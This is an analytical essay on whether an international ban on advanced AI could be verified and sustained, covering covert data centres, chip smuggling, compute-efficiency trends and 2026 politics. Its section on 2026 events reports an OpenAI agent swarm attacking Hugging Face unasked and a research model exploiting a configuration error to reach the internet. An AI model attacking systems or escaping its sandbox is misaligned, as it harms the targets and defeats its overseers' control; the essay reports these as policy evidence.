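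Inspectors could also track purchases of the many specialised components a data centre needs besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find undeclared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that a covert project would be expensive and might leave a substantial money trail. Scher and Thiergart think agencies could be ready to follow that trail in less than a year.

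The record of American export controls suggests that a government would struggle to keep track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

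A treaty that China had joined would be easier to enforce than export controls it opposes, since China would have to declare the smuggled chips and let inspectors in. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, those chips would be an obvious choice to hide, because inspectors could not trace them through the sellers' records.

### Large and small data centres

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The chips turn nearly all of it into heat, and removing that heat takes a large cooling plant, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

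The table combines these detection limits with the time each site would need for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs behind the leading models of early 2025. As before, the chips are assumed to run at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | How it looks from outside | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 29 days |
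| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant for its size | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like many commercial buildings | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 79 years |

For now, most sites that satellites would miss are too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. That would change if developers learned to train one with a hundredth of the computation.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have much better tools, so the result doesn't show that smaller sites can't be found.

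Electricity records also help, since a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings use less after hours. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably an undercount, that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. An international inspectorate could visit all of those. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses in the United States use about that much power. If inspectors screened a million such businesses with a method that wrongly flagged only 1 per cent, they would have to search 10,000 ordinary businesses to be sure of finding a single secret data centre.

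All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

### The hidden project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project modelled a covert AI project in detail as part of Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China. Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and the others can be traced through customer records. As a worst case, the plan assumes that China has hidden the remaining 1.5 per cent and is using them to train a dangerous military AI.

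The covert project in the scenario is smaller than Alexander's figure of 1.5 per cent. At the start of 2029 it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of some 200 million worldwide, or 0.25 per cent, whereas 1.5 per cent would be 3 million. The scenario's modellers are 80 per cent confident that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander's figure is therefore close to the pessimistic end of their range, and the scenario's covert project is towards the lower end.

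Plan A expects a hidden project to progress slowly because computing power is a main driver of AI research. In its scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to research, which gives the open projects 200 times as much computing power as the hidden one. Plan A also proposes that the open projects improve mainly by using more chips, with tight limits on new methods. A hidden project could steal a new method through spying, but it would gain nothing from learning that its rivals had bought another ten million chips. Alexander says that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo similarly says that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

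This is a good argument for Plan A but a much weaker one for a ban. Under Plan A, the hidden project falls behind because the open projects keep advancing. Under a ban, the open projects would have stopped, so a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents might be the most advanced in the world within a year or two. It could do a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. Having fewer chips for experiments than today's leading companies would slow it down, but it would not have to keep pace with anyone. The model also only has to cover about a decade. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's position is that people can slow superintelligence down but can't stave it off.

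Plan A reports substantial uncertainty about covert projects, and members of its team had different intuitions. The team expects to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but only with better lie detectors and monitoring technology that have yet to be developed. Without those advances, the team still thinks a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be detected, but is less sure. It worries much more about covert projects if the deal begins after AI systems have started to speed up AI research, because a hidden project would then start with those systems.

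### Research that needs few chips

A ban on research would be harder to check than a ban on large training runs. Peter Barnett studied the innovations behind two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that about half of those innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight would cost around $250,000 at 2025 prices. Few people own that many, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

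About two-thirds of the innovations in the study needed less than 16 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty would require owners to declare any cluster above that size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft and employs Scher, concludes that the treaty's chip limits alone would block only about a third of such research.

However, people in the industry report that many ideas work on a small model and fail on a large one, and several of the most important improvements have shown their full benefit only at scale. A secret team would eventually have to test its ideas on a bigger cluster. If it used a monitored data centre, inspectors who reviewed the training code could notice an unfamiliar method. They would not notice anything if the team had its own large hidden cluster. A secret laboratory with eight chips is therefore much less dangerous if nobody has a secret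 data centre with 50,000.

The number of people involved is also fairly small. Scher thinks tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to frontier research. The institute guesses that if the best 500 stopped, methods would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate. Scher expects making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls this figure speculative. If it is right, a ban would slow research greatly, but even a few per cent of today's effort could add up to a lot over several decades.

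Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research. Eight concern covert projects, twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of known chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. He notes five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. In one of these, national leaders would announce that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.

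Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scientist in a dictatorship might care more about personal safety than money, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

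Other methods on the list have a weaker record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any member country, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever done so. The CIA makes its staff take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Scher would still treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, which seems sensible as long as nobody treats it as proof.

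Auditors and automated code review should work better on companies that have declared their AI work than on secret projects, partly because most declared companies want to stay within the law. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could have an AI search a company's code and show them only whether it found forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. But they would have to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had fooled the AI.

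The most serious difficulty comes from AI systems that can do research themselves. Scher expects them to do much, perhaps all, of this research by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few scientists, so there would be hardly anyone to interview, follow or persuade to defect. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for a ban on research too. Governments could at least monitor AI systems more closely than they could ethically monitor people.

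Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban on research. He also warns that governments could use some of these powers to suppress legitimate science or political opponents. That risk is small for a whistleblower hotline and much greater for software that records everything a researcher does on a computer.

### How long a project could stay hidden

Even a modest yearly chance of detection adds up over a long project. If other governments have the same chance *d* of discovering a secret project each year, a five-year project stays hidden throughout with probability (1 − *d*)⁵.

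| Yearly chance of detection | Still hidden after 2 years | Still hidden after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% |

A project's length matters about as much as the quality of the inspectors. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent a year, a two-year project is almost three times as likely to escape notice as a five-year one.

Nobody knows the right value of *d*. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 17 years under a treaty before a senior defector exposed it. The chance of a programme staying secret that long would be about 1 in 6 if the yearly chance of exposure were 10 per cent, and about 1 in 430 if it were 30 per cent. Under a treaty without inspections, the yearly chance of exposing a determined great power's programme may therefore be 10 per cent or less. An AI treaty with inspections ought to do better, though we can't tell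 from one case by how much.

The number of people in the project also affects *d*. If each of 500 staff had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it is 39 per cent. With 20 staff, it is 2 per cent. A closed state could make each person's chance of reporting much smaller by watching its scientists and stopping their families from leaving the country. Automated research would let a project manage with 20 people, which is another reason to worry about it.

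The table may also make detection look more likely than it is, because some projects hide better than others. Suppose half of all projects have a 10 per cent chance of being found each year and the other half have a 50 per cent chance. The average is 30 per cent, and at that rate the table shows 17 per cent of projects staying hidden for five years. In this example 31 per cent would, because the careless projects are caught early and most of those left are careful.

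We can use these figures to estimate the annual chance of a breach. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that some government starts a five-year project, and that half of the projects that stay hidden build AGI. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent a year, a project has a 0.59 chance of staying hidden for five years. The annual chance of a breach is then 0.05 × 0.59 × 0.5, or about 1.5 per cent, which gives a 77 per cent chance of a breach within a century. With a yearly detection chance of 30 per cent, the chance of a breach is about 0.4 per cent a year and 34 per cent over a century. With 50 per cent, it is about 0.08 per cent a year and 8 per cent over a century. Better detection would probably also deter some governments from starting, which would lower the chance of a breach further.

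Detection helps only if it comes early enough and leads to action. A government that learns of a project a week before it finishes has little time to respond.

### The objection that states will cheat

Critics of MIRI's draft treaty often say that China, or some other country, would sign and then start a secret project. MIRI replies that it designed the treaty's inspections and penalties with cheating in mind, but it does not claim that inspectors would find everything. The reply includes a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and adds that nobody knows. The upper figure is the size of Plan A's covert project. If a fifth of hidden chips failed each year, 500,000 would fall to about 160,000 in five years and 54,000 in ten. Those losses would weaken a state that kept its chips in reserve for many years, but a state that began training immediately would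 still have most of its chips when it needed them.

The reply relies heavily on leaders being afraid. The institute thinks leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would spend billions on inspections, accept intrusive ones at home, and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused inspections. It calls this "verification at gunpoint". Leaders that frightened would also be less inclined to cheat. But a treaty has to restrain leaders who sign under pressure and privately think the danger is exaggerated, and only the risk of getting caught would deter them.

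One commenter asked what would stop a drug cartel from building a superintelligence, since cartels have plenty of money and an interest in unusual weapons. The institute admitted that the problem is not trivial, but answered that governments would keep chips from cartels much as they keep nuclear material from terrorists, that few people know how to build frontier models, and that most of those people would not want to work for a cartel. This answer is fairly persuasive as long as AGI requires a large data centre and a team of rare specialists. A secret state project is the more serious concern, because a state has both and an army to guard the site.

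Under a long ban, nobody would be doing the research openly, so inspectors would also know less and less about what a hidden project could have achieved. The institute mentions one possible remedy, a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a covert one might have, to show how far the covert one could have got. The institute's author has mixed feelings about it. The shadow project would give governments a better idea of the danger, but if it made good progress, the inspectors would be building what the treaty forbids.

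## How long a limit on computing power would hold

The strongest technical argument that AGI will eventually arrive is that better methods keep lowering the compute needed to train a given system. According to *The Closing Window*, once developers can train dangerous systems with less compute than a ban allows, governments have to lower the limit. If the requirement keeps falling, people can eventually train such systems on machines too small to monitor, and controlling chips stops working. How soon that happens depends on how fast the requirement falls and how much a ban would slow the fall. It may never happen if the requirement stops falling while training still takes machines large enough to monitor.

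### How fast the requirement has fallen

The best-known estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of next-word prediction. Larger models with more training data predict better, in a fairly regular way. The team assumed that better methods act like a steady yearly increase in a model's size and data, and calculated the increase that best fit the results. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other figures of three- or fourfold a year, though one is a guess by Dario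 Amodei.

Ho later worked with a different team and got about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. They then used the equation

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they needed families of models that differed in size but shared the same methods. They had three, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same improvement from compute alone would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

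The weak point is *k*, which comes from only 12 models. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

Scher got much higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. For each level of capability on a widely used index, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it. From 2023 to 2025, the minimum compute fell 16-fold a year at the median level and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models beat a Qwen2.5 model released 7.5 months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model does more of its reasoning while answering, so it costs more to run.

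A trend fitted to only a few models can be badly wrong. At one level of capability, Scher's method shows the compute needed falling 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 reached that level about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used far less compute, but methods had not improved enough in that week to explain the difference. When a critic objected that the results depended on two wasteful models, Scher removed both. The average fell to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

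Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody already has. Those developers can distil the stronger model, and they know that the goal is achievable. Under a ban that had worked so far, there would be no AGI to copy, so the lower estimates are a better guide to how soon the first AGI could be built. The higher estimates would matter if someone broke the ban and built AGI, and others then tried to do the same with less computing power.

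In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho compares all of these estimates and settles on about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. He admits that his 2024 paper wrongly treated all developers as equally skilled at any given date, and that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress much lower or higher.

### Closing a 2,500-fold gap

Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a secret project has 16 H100s, the most that an owner could keep undeclared under MIRI's draft treaty. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, the chips do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so the capability takes 2,500 times as much compute as the project has. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a year of computing on the 16 chips would be enough after 7.1 years (ln 2,500 ÷ ln 3).

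The last column of the table assumes that restrictions cut the rate of improvement to a tenth on a logarithmic scale, so a threefold improvement takes ten years instead of one.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 16 H100s are enough | Time at a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.1 years | 71 years |
| 6-fold | 4.4 years | 44 years |
| 16-fold | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| 60-fold | 1.9 years | 19 years |

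Only the comparison between the columns is informative. Slowing research to a tenth of its rate makes the limit last ten times as long, whatever the starting figure. The figures are not forecasts of AGI, because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, and the starting figure of 5 × 10²⁶ could be far too high or far too low.

A stricter limit on chips achieves much less by itself. Cutting the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 chips to one would gain only 2.5 years if the computing requirement fell to a third each year. If slower research reduced that rate to a tenth, the same cut would gain 25 years.

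A larger hidden cluster would close the gap sooner. With 1,000 H100s, which could fit in a building that looks like an ordinary commercial one, the gap is about 40-fold. It would close in 3.4 years at the rate of threefold a year, or in 34 years at a tenth of that rate.

The legal limit would fail before the 16-chip limit did. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the capability in the example would fit within the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP after 5.7 years. A monitored data centre could then train it lawfully unless governments had lowered the ceiling. To keep up, they would have to cut the ceiling to a third every year. After about four years it would be down to 10²² FLOP, below which the draft now requires no approval. Some good models have already been trained with only four to five times the ceiling. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 took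 about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

### Whether research would continue

The requirement would fall this quickly only if people kept finding better methods. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent. If progress were proportional to effort, the 7.1 years in the table would then become between 71 and about 700 years.

Progress is probably not proportional to effort. Researchers at rival companies duplicate a lot of one another's work, so losing nine-tenths of them might reduce progress by less than nine-tenths. But those who carried on in secret could not share their results, which would slow them down further. AI systems, however, could replace many of the missing researchers. If they raised the effective effort to 30 per cent of today's, the 71 years would shrink to 24.

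A ban on new algorithms might also fail to stop progress that comes from better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Epoch AI's rate of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not that different. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gain. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with every combination of public designs and public datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold.

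Measured together, those improvements came to only 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, the gap in the example would take 17 years to close even without a ban. But Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in under half an hour. The gains may be bigger in larger models. The improved datasets were also mostly better selections from the same stock of web pages, and better selection from a fixed stock can only help so much. Scher thinks a lasting halt has to cover data as well as chips and algorithms.

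Faster chips would also shorten the time a limit could hold. If ordinary computers kept doubling in speed every two years, people could own increasingly powerful machines without attracting attention, while the computing power required fell. Even if research on methods slowed to a tenth of the threefold rate, the two trends together would close the gap in about 17 years, compared with 71 if chips did not improve. This is a strong reason for the draft's restrictions on chip research, and for applying them to more than specialised AI chips.

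*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, and finds that they eventually do unless the progress that everyone shares falls all the way to zero. In the 16-chip example, however, a rate that only shrinks towards zero might be enough to stop a secret project. Suppose progress starts at a tenth of the threefold rate and slows by 2 per cent each year, as the easy ideas run out and experienced researchers retire. All future improvements would then add up to about 240-fold, so the 2,500-fold gap would never close.

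### Gains that need large scale

A cap on compute may itself slow the search for better methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho's team estimated for 2012–2023. They replaced the newer components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all the changes they tested made less than a tenfold difference together.

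They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer, introduced by Google in 2017, is the basis of nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher standard, which took larger training runs. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimated that the transformer's advantage was 352-fold, or 1,300-fold when combined with a later change in how developers balance a model's size against its data. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer and this later change account for 88 per cent of the progress they could explain.

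Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms. A developer who stays small gains little from an idea that works best at large scale, and may not notice its value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of this effect. Suppose capability equals compute times the quality of the methods, but quality above the amount of compute has no effect. If compute stays fixed at 1,000 units, better methods can raise capability to a million at most.

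The evidence for this is still thin. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result for 2023 is an extrapolation to 10²². The study also leaves out the recent gains from training models to reason. Moreover, a secret project with only sixteen H100s would get the full benefit of existing methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage is 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and sixteen H100s do more than ten times that much computation in a year. A cap would slow such a project only if future improvements needed even larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also points out that developers may have found so many methods that suit large models because they were building large models. People confined to small clusters would look for other methods.

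Scher relies on Peter Barnett's study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, but Barnett comes to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He thinks caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, since a cap at the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 could still have allowed half of the 36 innovations he examined. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and cites DeepSeek-V3 as a near-frontier model from a company with restricted access to hardware. That example is weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek still trained the model on about 2,000 advanced chips.

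Barnett and Gundlach and colleagues could both be right, because Barnett counts innovations while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one contributes. Half of the innovations might provide far less than half of the gains. But the transformer is evidence against the idea that a cap would prevent the big discoveries. Its inventors needed very little compute to find it. They trained it on a single machine with eight chips, each much weaker than an H100, although its full value appeared only when other people scaled it up.

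### A sudden advance or another method

Much of the progress came from a few big steps, which a yearly average can hide. If someone found a new design with an advantage as large as the transformer's 352-fold, the gap in the example would drop at once from 2,500-fold to about sevenfold. At a tenth of the threefold yearly rate, closing the remaining gap would take 18 years, instead of 71 for the full gap. Having fewer researchers would make such a discovery less likely in any given year, but inspectors might get no warning of it.

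Steven Byrnes studies how AI might learn the way a brain does. In a 2025 essay, he argued that AGI will probably come from a method nobody has invented yet, closer to how the human brain learns than to today's language models. He expects it to need so little compute that a small group could build it without a data centre, and he thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take little further research. If he is right, limits on large clusters would not stop such a group, and how long a ban lasted would not depend on the efficiency of language models.

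People do learn from far less text than language models, which counts in favour of his view. But researchers have tried for decades to copy the brain's way of learning without getting close, and they might go on failing. Even if the chance of success were only 0.5 per cent a year, the chance that someone found the method within a century would be 39 per cent. Only restrictions on research could lower that figure, and those are hardest to enforce on small groups.

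### Where the floor lies

The compute needed for AGI cannot fall forever, because any method needs some computation. The brain gives a rough idea of how low it might go. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at that speed a brain does roughly 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty, which is the draft treaty's ceiling for a single training run. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would do as much in less than five years.

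The match with the draft's ceiling is a coincidence, and the estimate is very uncertain. One of Carlsmith's main methods gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 10²² to 10²⁶ operations over thirty years. He was also estimating how much computing would be enough with the right software, which nobody has and which may be extremely hard to write.

The calculation also leaves out what evolution built into the brain before birth. An engineer who didn't know what that was might need far more than 10²⁴ operations to make up for it. One person also masters only a few kinds of work by thirty, while AGI has to match people across nearly all of them. A thousand separate educations would bring the total to 10²⁷ operations, though AGI might need fewer because much of what people learn overlaps.

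AGI might also need less computation than the estimate for the brain. Evolution had to build the brain from living cells, on a small supply of energy, and was under no pressure to minimise arithmetic. A computer doesn't have to spend years learning to walk, and it can start from a copy of what another system has learned. The brain is therefore evidence that AGI might be possible at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it doesn't prove this or set a firm lower limit.

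How long a limit on compute could last depends heavily on the floor, the least compute that could produce AGI. If the floor is near 10²⁴ FLOP, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach AGI in about five years once somebody knew how, so the ban would depend on preventing people from finding or using that knowledge. If the floor is 10²⁶ FLOP, the same cluster would need about 500 years. No discovery could make 16 of these chips enough within a human lifetime, so the limit could hold for as long as inspectors controlled all much larger clusters.

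## Whether governments would keep a ban in force

Inspectors can enforce a ban only for as long as governments want them to. Governments would first have to adopt the ban, and later governments, some led by people who were children when it began, would have to keep it. The events of 2026 are useful evidence about whether governments would adopt a ban, but to judge how long they would keep it, we have to rely mostly on evidence from other technologies and on argument.

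### From the July letter to the November essays

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The same month 1,224 AI workers signed a letter calling for regulation to "pace the frontier" and buy time. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had stopped training the model behind the attack. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports that President Trump floated further controls on AI. A Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create an emergency power to shut systems down. But it would also permanently override state laws, according to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

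In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for AI development to slow down, though he said this did not mean halting it. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make models safer. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

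Altman agreed with him, but Trump did not. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump resisted a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic. Only two months earlier, Trump had been considering tighter controls.

Later in September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems but had not verified the company's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

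On 23 September, Sanders and Casar announced their bill, which would create a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In the same weeks, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls but asked for practical solutions. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act at once instead of waiting for another warning.

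The White House preferred agreements that did not require anyone to stop developing AI. It announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and leading companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that supports the use of outside evaluators. Critics quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to win over the public and set the terms of their own supervision.

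In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Two weeks later, on the panel where Hodak warned of a surveillance state, Hendrycks explained why he had come to support an indefinite pause. Constantin reports that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so he now wanted "a more blunt intervention".

The companies proposed milder measures on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law with audits, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the next one. He called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks and try a 14-day version of the wait. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman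 argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits would rise as confidence in safety grew.

### How far this is from a ban

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed Amodei's proposals but estimates that they would gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calculates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but even delays ten times as long would fall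 far short of a halt.

Outsiders can't check much of this either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, notes that the only evidence for the original training date comes from Anthropic. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying the run by more than a month. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

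The companies can fairly reply that a firm acting alone loses ground to its rivals. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether its rivals were working to similar standards. A law that bound everyone would remove that disadvantage. So Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build AI safely. A worldwide ban that worked would address only the first.

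American politics makes a ban before 2029 unlikely. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Sanders and Casar bills are in committee, that their pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that violators could face 20 years in prison. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again in January. Trump can veto them until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. His position on the subject is not fixed, since he changed it between July and September, but he may not change it back.

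Public feeling helps supporters of a ban, though not all of it concerns AGI. According to Landes, voters passed about 33 of some 45 local measures restricting data centres, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how anger about data centres merged with fear of rogue agents during the summer. Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson are now on the same side. This coalition could pass a law, but some members might lose interest if their electricity got cheaper.

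The financial stake in continuing AI development has grown too. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Index funds then had to buy the stock, so many people with ordinary pensions will lose money if Congress bans the company's main line of research.

China would have to agree as well. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Amodei would negotiate while keeping chips from China. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he and OpenAI support three export bills,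 one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. A chip shortage may make China more willing to bargain, but it also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make any later treaty harder to enforce.

### Barnett and Heninger on a long halt

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of an indefinite halt. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone. A halt that governments lifted after 12 years could count, so he was estimating the chance that governments adopt a ban and keep it for roughly a decade, not the chance that it lasts for ever.

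Barnett describes three routes to such a halt. Governments could write it into law. They could extend a stop that was meant to be short, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became a plan to close every reactor. Or they could regulate so strictly that nobody builds anything, which is roughly what happened to American nuclear power. He expects a temporary stop on AI to be extended by default. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions, so a regulator who demands proof may wait for decades. The longer the stop lasts, the more computing power developers might have when it ends, which gives governments another reason to extend it.

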